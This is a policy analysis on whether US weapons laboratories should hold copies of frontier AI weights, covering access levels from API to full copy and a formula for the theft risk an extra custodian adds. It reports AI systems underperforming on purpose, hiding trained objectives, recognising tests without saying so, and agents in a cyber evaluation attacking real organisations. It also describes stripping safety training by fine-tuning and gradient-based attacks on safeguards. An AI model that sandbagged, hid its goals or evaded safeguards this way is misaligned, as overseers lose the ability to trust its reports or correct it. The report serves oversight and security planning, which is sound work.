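Los Alamos began studying OpenAI's models in other ways before it had any weights. It announced a project with OpenAI on the safe use of AI in biology in July 2024, and that October it published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The biology project looked at how researchers work with a chatbot rather than at what the chatbot knows, according to the laboratory. OpenAI has also described work with Los Alamos on whether its most advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. Testers can do much of this work by giving people access to a model and observing what they can do with it.

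Brian Spears, the director of AI at Livermore, showed how much an expert can learn about a model from its answers alone. In OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), a recorded talk, he described his first conversation with an o1-level model, which he had during someone else's meeting. He began with a steel bar under high pressure and made the physics harder at each step, from an undergraduate exercise to a problem he would normally give to a national laboratory's simulation codes. The model eventually recommended Hydra, an export-controlled Livermore code that had taken Spears three years to learn, but it could not run the code itself. He had found roughly where the model's ability ended, but he could not have learned from its answers whether it was holding anything back.

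Studying the weights would also require people with different interests from most of those Keating met. S. 2938 would have DOE look for scheming and loss of human control, and running o3 for weapons scientists would be little preparation for that. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, told Keating that he had no estimate of the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe and didn't think he had ever discussed the question with colleagues. Keating spoke to only a few people, though, and a physicist can reasonably treat o3 as a tool.

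### Newer models and the Genesis Mission

OpenAI had moved on from o3 to GPT-5.2 by the time of Spears's talk in December 2025. The Los Alamos announcement names only o3, but *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2025) refers to "o-series" models, so Venado may have received others. When Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of Congress in May, he still used o3 at Los Alamos as his example and called it a "then-frontier" model. A year after delivery, the copy was a poor guide to what the newest models could do. A laboratory that wanted to keep studying frontier models would need new deliveries, each with its own risk.

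Lehane called Los Alamos an exception because it had a suitable computer ready when the model became available. He urged Congress to fund more such capacity under government control. OpenAI would benefit commercially if the government could run more of its models, so his letter is better evidence that the company wants to repeat the arrangement than that the arrangement is secure. Lehane was writing about running models for national security missions, and he did not offer the weights for study.

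The government can use newer OpenAI models without holding their weights. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The service is hosted and approved under FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud products. The models became available there weeks after one of them took part in the July attack on outside systems. A DOE scientist who wanted to know why that model had behaved that way could prompt it through the service but could not record its internal activity.

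The Genesis Mission has brought more developers into contact with the laboratories. On December 18, 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) announced agreements with organizations "interested in collaborating" on the program. The same day, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described a memorandum to explore further joint work. Neither announcement is evidence that another closed model has moved to a laboratory. Scoles (2026) reported in *Genesis is sold as AI for science* that the program's first public challenges pointed toward nuclear weapons. Some of the program's work would therefore suit a classified machine such as Venado.

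Livermore has also been piloting xAI's model Grok since the end of June 2025. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI's Grok* found the pilot in DOE's inventory of its AI uses. DOE listed pre-deployment testing as still in progress. Staff have used Grok to answer general questions, summarize information and write documents. They could do this over an ordinary connection to xAI's servers, so the pilot is little evidence of whether xAI would trust Livermore with its weights.

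### Anthropic's testing and OpenAI's later terms

Anthropic has worked with NNSA to test its Claude models for nuclear risk, which is closer to government study than any publicly listed use of Venado. But this work, like the classified testing under the CAISI agreements, could be done without giving a laboratory a copy of the weights. It is therefore a precedent for evaluating a closed model, but it does not show that Anthropic gave NNSA its weights.

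Relations between Anthropic and the government broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. If a laboratory had held Claude's weights, it could no longer have used them. A custody agreement would need to settle in advance what happens to the weights in such a dispute.

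OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that the company manages and updates, and that cleared OpenAI staff would be involved. The company also said it was not providing models without safety training or with their guardrails off. These terms are a more recent guide to OpenAI's position than the Venado agreement, and they would rule out an important part of weight research, which is removing a model's safeguards to study what it can do without them. To do that, a laboratory would need OpenAI to agree to something it did not give the Pentagon.

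## Deciding whether a study needs the weights

A laboratory that asks a developer for a copy of the weights needs a good reason. The simplest way to check whether it has one is to name the question the study should answer, then find the least access that would answer it. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to match with any level of access. It is much better to ask whether the model can answer questions that only a weapon designer could answer, because scientists could settle that by giving the model those questions and marking its answers, without needing the weights.

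### From an API to a full copy

Developers can give testers roughly five levels of access. Levels further down the table generally reveal more and are harder to protect. Fine-tuning means further training on a small set of examples.

| Access | What testers can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| API | Send inputs and read outputs | Whether a refusal comes from missing knowledge or from a safeguard |
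| API with safeguards removed | See what the model can do when nothing blocks the answer | Whether the model is underperforming, and what happens inside it |
| Activation interface | Record or analyze the model's internal activity from outside | Anything the developer did not build the interface to return |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Retrain the model on chosen examples and test the result | The altered weights |
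| Full copy | Run, record and alter the model without the developer watching | How the developer trained the model, and on what data |

A developer removes the safeguards by turning off the filters that check inputs and outputs, and may also supply a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. CAISI receives models with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Some filters are disabled when UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models' cyberattack capabilities. Testers have to trust that the version they receive otherwise matches the one the developer sells.

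A laboratory could hold all of a model's weights and still not have the training data, the source code or the results of the developer's own tests. For some questions, these would be more useful than the weights. They are also easier to hand over, because nobody can run them as a model.

Researchers usually call access to inputs and outputs "black-box," full access to the internals "white-box," and anything in between "grey-box." *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, recommends these as shared terms for developers, testers and governments. They are too coarse for a decision about custody, because people use "white-box" both for analyzing a model on the developer's servers and for taking the model away, and only the second creates a new custodian.

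### The case against relying on an API

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made an early and thorough case for giving outside testers more than API access. It starts from the fact that nobody can try every input. Testing can therefore prove that a model can give a harmful answer, but finding none may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions.

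Testers with access to the internals can search better for inputs that break the safeguards. They can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, and use them to guide the search. Many of the inputs they find this way look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them.

A model's internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. Prompting could reveal cases of this but could never rule it out. If a classifier could not predict from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the answers did not depend on the user's claim. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

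Their last main argument concerns fine-tuning. In several studies, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples had almost entirely undone models' safety training. A model that refuses every dangerous request may therefore still have the dangerous knowledge.

All this supports giving testers more than an API, but it offers little support for having national laboratories hold the weights. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access allows. Testers can use gradient-based attacks, analyze internal activity and fine-tune the model with what they call "de facto white-box" access, which lets testers run their own procedures on the model but not copy it. On their list, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. They propose leaving the model on the developer's servers, or bringing testers to the developer's site.

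Other researchers have questioned how much access testers need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and notes that it works on any model, shows how the system behaves in practice, and carries lower risks. On this view, anyone who wants deeper access should explain what it is for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to answer that in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They suggest black-box access for a minor update, and white-box access when a model shows a sudden jump in ability or when the decision to release it depends on the tests. Casper is a co-author, so this is more a refinement of his position than a retreat from it. Charnock and colleagues also stress that testers need enough time. UK AISI and another evaluator had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5,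 and even a laboratory with all the weights would not learn much in five days.

For a weapons laboratory, the more important objection is that the safeguards Casper and colleagues propose protect the developer's secrets but not the tester's, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out. If the model never leaves the developer's servers, the developer can see the test. This is a nuisance for a university, whose questions may end up in the next model's training data, but it rules out the method for a laboratory whose questions are classified.

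### What experiments have found

To compare levels of access fairly, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, so they usually plant a behavior in a model and ask someone else to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Such a search can therefore succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to measure what each kind of access contributes.

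Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or secretly favoring one country's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which had a second AI model write many varied prompts, raised the rate to between 52% and 58% and did not need the studied model's internals.

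Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with tougher training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. In one version of a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, ordinary chat exposed the bias in 1 of 16 attempts, a tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable concepts exposed it in 8, and a prompting tool exposed it in 15.

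Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, using models they had trained to use a secret and deny knowing it. The most effective method was to write the opening words of the model's reply so that the most likely continuation would reveal the secret. It worked more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Reading the model's internal activity also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, in which case the secret doesn't appear in its internal activity.

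These results should make a laboratory cautious about asking for weights to look for hidden behaviors, but they aren't conclusive. The planted behaviors came from narrow extra training on open models, and a flaw that arose during a frontier model's normal training might be harder to bring out with prompts. The investigator in *AuditBench* was also a fairly small AI model that often used its tools badly, and skilled scientists might learn more from the same data. In the meantime, a laboratory can ask the developer for an API that lets testers write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue raw text. Ordinary customers may not have these features, but the developer could enable them for testers without releasing any weights.

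Prompting does much worse on a model trained to perform badly on purpose, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team five models, two of which they had trained to underperform on certain tests. After 160 hours of work with prompts and readings of internal activity, the team classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

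The retraining was more useful than that score suggests. A single correct worked example restored the full performance of the underperforming models. It also improved some of the honest models, so the team could not reliably tell the two groups apart. But to judge how dangerous a model could be, a laboratory needs to see its full ability and does not need to know whether it was holding back. Fine-tuning is the right tool for that, and it can be done on the developer's machines. These models responded to an artificial trigger, though, and a model that held back without one might be harder to retrain.

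In some cases the training data may be a better place to look than either the model's responses to prompts or its weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a fixed set of prompting methods never exposed a loyalty planted in small models unless the tester knew whom it served, but screening the training data did flag the planted examples.

The best evidence for reading internal activity concerns whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. If it does, its good behavior in the test may not carry over. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns Claude's internal activity into sentences. In 16% of trials testing for destructive behavior during coding, the sentences suggested that Claude recognized the test, though it never said so in its answers. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming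 problems, and under 1% in real conversations.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar result in six open models. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, the probe ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time at the best point in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had noticed a test, so anyone reading only the answers would have missed the distinction.

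Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, argues from such findings that outside testers need white-box access. Apollo would benefit from that access, but the argument is sound as far as it goes, because testers can't correct for something the outputs don't show. The tools are still crude. In Heidari and colleagues' study, the probe's reading of a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. Dubach (2026) reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that Anthropic's tool helped an investigator uncover a planted flaw four to five times as often as without it, but still in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Dubach also notes that the tool's sentences sound like thoughts partly because the developers began its training with another model's guesses at what such thoughts would sound like.

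None of these experiments compared a remote interface with a full copy of the same model. They give a laboratory grounds to ask for activation records and the ability to fine-tune. A laboratory that requests the weights themselves needs another reason, such as keeping its test questions secret or distrusting the developer.

### Remote interfaces and secure enclaves

An activation interface would let a scientist at Livermore send a prompt to the developer's servers and get back a record of the model's internal activity, or the result of an analysis run there. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which testers write their analysis using a mock model and the developer then runs it on the real one. Developers already sell limited remote fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals as "currently highly limited."

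Deciding what the interface may return is difficult. Casper and colleagues warn that some kinds of internal data would let a tester reconstruct the weights, so a developer would have to review unusual requests, and somebody would have to settle disputes about them. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal facts about its size and design. The tester also has no easy way to confirm that the data came from the model the developer plans to release, and the developer can see every request.

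Secure enclaves are meant to keep the developer's weights hidden from the tester and the tester's questions hidden from the developer. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps everything in its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the tester each check the fingerprint against the software they agreed on before sending in the weights and the test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. To break the arrangement, someone would need the chip's secrets, a flaw in the software, or the cooperation of both the manufacturer and the machine's owner.

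UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, and a public set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours once they had loaded both. The trial showed that the procedure worked, but it gave little evidence of whether a company would trust the procedure, because neither side had put anything secret at risk.

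A pilot with real secrets followed in 2026. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with private test prompts, some of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The hazard prompts came from the unpublished part of a benchmark owned by another organization, MLCommons. An outside research institute, AVERI, encrypted them and graded the answers. The enclave was meant to hide the weights from the testers and the prompts from Google.

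The protection was incomplete, though. Google could not run the model using only open software, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. Google also owned the cloud, and its service signed and verified the fingerprint. A laboratory that distrusted the developer would want someone else to do this. The pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a one-terabyte model would need at least thirteen such chips connected by encrypted links. Trask and colleagues leave that setup for future work. They found that legal work and code review took more effort than the computing.

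Enclaves suit a fixed test better than open-ended research. Both sides must approve the code before it runs, so a scientist who noticed something odd in the model's internal activity would need fresh approval to follow it up. Classified questions also remain classified when encrypted, so the government would still have to approve the machine for classified work. The developer could not check the fingerprint over the internet if the machine were behind an air gap, and would probably have to send cleared staff to check it on site. If that worked, a laboratory could run a closed model on its own classified network without becoming a full custodian.

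### Four studies and the access they need

Suppose a weapons laboratory wants to know whether a new model can give answers that contain Restricted Data. Its scientists need to question the model and grade its answers, with the safeguards removed so that refusals don't hide what it can produce. An API is enough for unclassified questions, and the laboratory should start with those, since a model that fails them may not need the classified test. But the laboratory can't send classified questions to a developer's ordinary servers, however well it encrypts the connection. The model has to run on a system the government has approved for those questions, either at the laboratory or in a classified cloud. The testers don't need to read the weights, so the laboratory should ask for a sealed copy that they can only prompt, and agree to delete it when the test ends.

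A cyber benchmark rarely needs the weights. Testers give the model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, so an API with the safeguards removed is enough. The test environment is the bigger danger. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI found that agents with open internet access in one of its cyber evaluations had carried out potentially harmful activity against real people and organizations. It had run the challenge 122 times across several models. Holding the weights would not have prevented this. A sealed-off practice network would help much more, and its only outside link could be a monitored connection to the developer's model. If the laboratory worries that its tasks will end up in training data, it could try an enclave. It would need the model on a classified system only if the tasks involved classified weaknesses, for example in military equipment.

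The strongest case for a full copy is the search for hidden objectives, because scientists can't say in advance which analyses they'll need and may try and discard several in a day. The developer might also be under suspicion, which would make results from an interface it controls poor evidence. Even so, the laboratory should start with the better prompting tools, since those did best in *AuditBench*, and ask for the training data, activation records and remote fine-tuning. A copy exposes the developer to a permanent risk of theft, which convenience alone doesn't justify, so the laboratory should request one only when it can name an analysis that the developer's interface can't run or give a specific reason to doubt what the interface returns.

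To study how easily someone could train away a model's safeguards, the laboratory could send batches of harmful examples to the developer for training and measure how many it took before the model stopped refusing. The developer would have to switch off any screening of the examples, and the altered model would stay on its machines. The result is an upper limit on the effort required, because a thief with the weights might find an easier method that the developer's interface doesn't allow. If a few dozen examples are enough, the laboratory doesn't need a copy of the weights. If thousands fail, the developer may want to claim that its safeguards would survive a theft. Testers could check that claim only with unrestricted access to the weights, so that they could attack them with any method, either in a secure room at the developer's site or with a copy of their own.

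## Estimating the theft risk that one more custodian adds

A laboratory that receives a copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. How much this adds to the risk depends on who wants the model, how well its present holders protect it, and how well the laboratory would protect its own copy. Too few cases are known to measure any of this directly. A simple formula can still help, because the laboratory and the developer can control some of the quantities in it.

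### Attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point for this estimate, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts and on published cases. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though mostly to steal other kinds of data.

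RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level to match each class. Experts scored how feasible each method of theft was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND adds a protective measure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it guards against. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for state hackers, so a company that plans for criminals can easily overlook them.

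| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, with all copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage, software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat program |
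| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, secure enclaves |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

A classified DOE network would already have some of the SL5 measures, but SL5 also requires everything from the levels below, eight independent layers of security, and software and hardware from extremely reliable suppliers. Air gaps can also be breached. One expert told RAND that tests of Secret and Top Secret networks detected unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software that had crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years.

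The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The requirements for the two highest levels are therefore informed judgments about what might work, and a laboratory that met all of them could still have the weights stolen.

A laboratory copy goes against some of RAND's advice. From SL2 upward, RAND recommends that a holder keep all its copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, since many other protections depend on this. It lists "additional (less secure) copies" as one of 38 methods of theft. Attackers once got Uber's user data from backups kept in a less protected environment. At SL3, RAND also recommends reducing the number of people with access. Some of the experts wanted that number in the low tens, while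 others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's advice doesn't rule out a second custodian, and the settings it considered include a model running on another organization's premises. But the second copy needs to be at least as secure as the first, or much of the money spent protecting the first is wasted.

### Where developers stand

Public estimates of developers' security levels are informal. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, put most developers between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a group trying to make SL5 possible, thought that most were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly SL3, with Anthropic using a few SL4 measures. If these guesses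 are right, developers gained about half a level in two years. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that, without a change of course, AI will be automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

Developers' public commitments are consistent with these estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop. The list includes criminals, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods, but not a state that designs a new attack for a specific target. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some other developers have made no public security commitments.

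A developer might therefore have a low chance of losing its weights to criminals and a high chance of losing them to a determined state. A single figure for "the risk of theft" combines the two, so an estimate should specify the type of attacker.

### The formula

Let *d* be the chance that the developer, or anyone else who already holds the weights, loses them within a year. Let *l* be the chance that the laboratory loses its copy in the same year. If the two are independent, the chance that nobody loses the weights is (1 − *d*)(1 − *l*). The chance of at least one theft is then

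1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *l*) = *d* + *l*(1 − *d*).

Without the laboratory the chance would be *d*, so the second copy adds *l*(1 − *d*).

Suppose, to show the arithmetic, that *d* is 10% and *l* is 3%, although nobody has measured either one. The total risk is then 12.7%, of which the laboratory adds 2.7 percentage points. If the laboratory keeps the copy for only 30 days and its risk is spread evenly over the year, its risk falls from 3% to 0.25%. If five such laboratories each hold a copy for the whole year, the chance that at least one copy is stolen from them is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1%.

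| Arrangement (all figures assumed) | Total risk in the year | Added by the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| No laboratory copy | 10.0% | None |
| One laboratory for 30 days | 10.2% | 0.2 points |
| One laboratory for a year | 12.7% | 2.7 points |
| Five laboratories for a year | 22.7% | 12.7 points |

A developer and a laboratory may never agree on whether *l* is 1% or 5%, but they can set the number of copies and the length of the stay in a contract. The table shows that both make a large difference whatever *l* is.

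The (1 − *d*) in the formula can make the laboratory look safer than it is. If the developer's own risk were 50%, the laboratory would add only 1.5 points because the model was already so likely to be stolen, even though the laboratory would be no more secure than before. If the developer instead cut its own risk from 10% to 1%, the total would fall to about 4%, and the laboratory would account for three-quarters of that. A laboratory that was secure enough when the agreement began could therefore become the main weakness a few years later, even if its own security stayed the same.

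The formula also gives two thefts the same weight as one. But if a criminal gang steals the developer's copy and a foreign government steals the laboratory's, the second theft does further harm. The expected number of thefts, which counts both, is *d* + *l*, or 0.13 a year in the example.

### When the risks are connected

The developer and the laboratory probably use similar chips and software, so the same flaw could expose both copies. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights. Shared flaws make the laboratory's copy add less risk than the formula gives, because a thief who could use one against the laboratory could also use it against the developer. If one of the laboratory's three percentage points of risk came from shared flaws, its copy would add about 1.8 points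 instead of 2.7.

That holds only while both sites are exposed. A developer can install a fix within hours, but on an air-gapped network somebody has to approve the fix and carry it in. If that took the laboratory months, attackers could use the published flaw against its copy in the meantime. Attackers often break in this way. From 2015 to 2018, criminals spread the SamSam ransomware through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012.

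Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose a foreign intelligence service can make one serious attempt, with a 10% chance of success at the developer and 3% at the laboratory. It will go after the developer, and the laboratory's copy adds no risk. If its chance at the laboratory were 20%, it would go there instead, and the total risk would rise from 10% to 20%. The formula would put that 10-point increase at 18 points because it assumes that the attacker tries both places.

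The strongest states can attack both sites more than once. At 1% per attempt, ten attempts have a 9.6% chance of at least one success. Splitting those attempts evenly between two equally secure sites would not change that chance, so the second copy would increase the risk only by attracting additional attempts. Foreign intelligence services already have other reasons to spy on a weapons laboratory, and an agent recruited to steal weapons designs could also take the weights. Keeping a copy there would therefore probably lead to some attempts that would not otherwise occur.

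Such an attacker cares more about the easiest route than about average security. A laboratory might have better guards and networks than the developer and still be the better target because one of its administrators is in debt. RAND warns that spending more on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in defenses against another.

Delivering the weights adds a risk that does not depend on how long the laboratory keeps them. If we assume a 0.2% chance of theft per delivery, one delivery would nearly double the risk that a 30-day study adds, from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. A laboratory that received a new model every month would add about 2 points a year from deliveries alone. Encrypting the weights and sending the key separately would greatly reduce this risk, because someone who stole the drive could not run the model.

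The 30-day figure also holds only if the copy is gone by day 31. RAND warns of leftover training files and forgotten "temporary" copies. A weight study would produce many such files, because each time scientists retrain the model, they create another version that a thief could run. If one stays on a backup drive, the risk continues on a system that nobody is monitoring.

### How many people can reach the weights

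If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of stealing or leaking the weights in a year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is close to *np* when *p* is small. Assume that *p* is 1 in 10,000. Thirty people then add up to a 0.3% risk, and 300 people to 3%, which is everything the earlier example allowed the laboratory for all kinds of theft together.

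Known espionage cases are a poor guide to *p* because they include only the spies who were caught, often after many years. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and a count made during that time would have classed her as loyal. A rate averaged over everyone with a clearance also includes many people whose access isn't worth much to a foreign government. A few dozen people who could copy a frontier model would be much more attractive recruits, so the general rate probably understates the risk they pose.

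Recruiters don't have to say whom they work for. RAND points out that they can tailor their story to the employee's beliefs, for example by posing as someone who wants AI companies to be more open or AI progress to slow down. Scientists who study dangerous models may well hold such views. A background investigation that looks for debts and foreign ties could miss a person who would never spy for China but might give the weights to a supposed whistleblower group. A large share of insider losses also comes from mistakes, which loyalty does not prevent.

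Since nobody knows *p*, the laboratory should concentrate on *n* and on what each person can do alone. At SL3, RAND requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations. Thirty people form 435 possible pairs. If both members of a pair had to be dishonest for a theft to succeed, and their choices were independent, the risk would fall from 0.3% to about 1 in 230,000. That estimate is far too optimistic, because a dishonest employee could trick an honest one into approving a transfer, or borrow a colleague's badge. But even a small part of the improvement would be worth having.

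Most scientists in a study could also work through software that lets them run experiments but not copy files. If hardware also limited the outgoing connection to one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take 93 days, long enough for somebody to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The objection about legitimate work is stronger for a weight study than for ordinary use, because recordings of a model's internal activity are much larger than its answers. Scientists could avoid some of this problem by analyzing the recordings on the machine that holds the weights and taking out only the results.

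### Leaks from other holders

In October 2023, OpenAI said it gave its proprietary and unreleased weights only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Less than two years later, Los Alamos had the weights for o3. As more organizations receive closed weights, the experience of earlier recipients becomes more relevant to estimating theft risk.

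RAND counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. The LLaMA leak better illustrates the risk of adding holders, because Meta was giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, so many people outside the company could have passed them on.

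The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This finding is consistent with the LLaMA leak if sharing by a legitimate recipient does not count as theft. The finding is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

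LLaMA's recipients had little in common with a classified laboratory. They could download the model to ordinary machines without a clearance or an air gap, and any one of them could post it publicly. A laboratory would have one copy and know the name of everyone with access to it. The leak is therefore weak evidence of how likely a classified site is to lose weights through carelessness. It is even weaker evidence about espionage, because a foreign service that wanted LLaMA had much easier ways to get it than recruiting a spy.

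*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. The group reportedly got in on the day Anthropic launched the program for the model's limited release, and used the model. That is much less serious than copying its weights, but a contractor that held the weights could have suffered the same lapse.

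The F-35 fighter jet program is a closer parallel for a government project with determined enemies. Ladish recounts that Chinese hackers stole many of the jet's plans by breaking into the program's less secure companies and using that access to get into others. A laboratory would also have suppliers, including the firms that build and maintain its computers. Before sending the weights, the developer would want to know which suppliers could have access to the machine holding them.

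### What a thief gains, and for how long

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models generally cost more. To use the weights, the thief needs computers to run them and a description of the model's structure, some of which the thief can work out from the weights. Running a model of the same generation as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

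The weights can also reveal some of the methods the developer used to build the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier RAND work to these methods, listing 44 ways to steal them and five matching security levels. A method can fit in a few lines of code or a remark at a conference, and it exists in documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalization, letting each person know only a part.

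By the same principle, a custody agreement should give a laboratory the weights and the code that runs them, but only the information about training that its study requires. S. 2938 would work against this by letting DOE also ask for the training data and design details. Even if the laboratory deletes the weights after 30 days, its scientists will remember what they learned.

Unreleased models are the most valuable to steal. Anyone can pay to use a released model, so stealing its weights mainly lets a thief avoid the developer's controls. Stealing an unreleased model also gives a rival abilities it could not otherwise buy. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that such models are the real risk to American interests, since they could strengthen China's military and economy. A laboratory that tests models before release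 would hold each one when it was most valuable to steal.

That value falls as others learn to build equally good models for less. Better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If this pace continued, matching a model that cost $200 million in computing would cost about $71 million after one year and $25 million after two. Cheaper chips would lower these figures further. But the cost would fall by only 8% in the first month, so a developer gains little by delaying a transfer for a few weeks.

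The harm from a stolen model depends only partly on what it would cost to replace. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because a rival could now build one cheaply. The theft stops mattering only when someone openly publishes a model with the same abilities, since anyone can then have them without stealing. Models do lose value as they age, so a laboratory can reduce what a theft would put at risk by requesting an older model whenever its research question allows. Last year's model may do nearly as well as this year's for studying how safeguards fail under retraining, but scientists have to test the newest model to find out whether it can design a weapon.

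The theft of a copy is worse if its safeguards have been removed, but how much worse depends on the thief. Ladish's group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A foreign government could do the same to any copy it stole, so the safeguards would hardly hinder it. A less skilled thief might fail, or might not know which dangerous abilities to look for. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could also redistribute an unrestricted version at scale, and then using it would take no skill.

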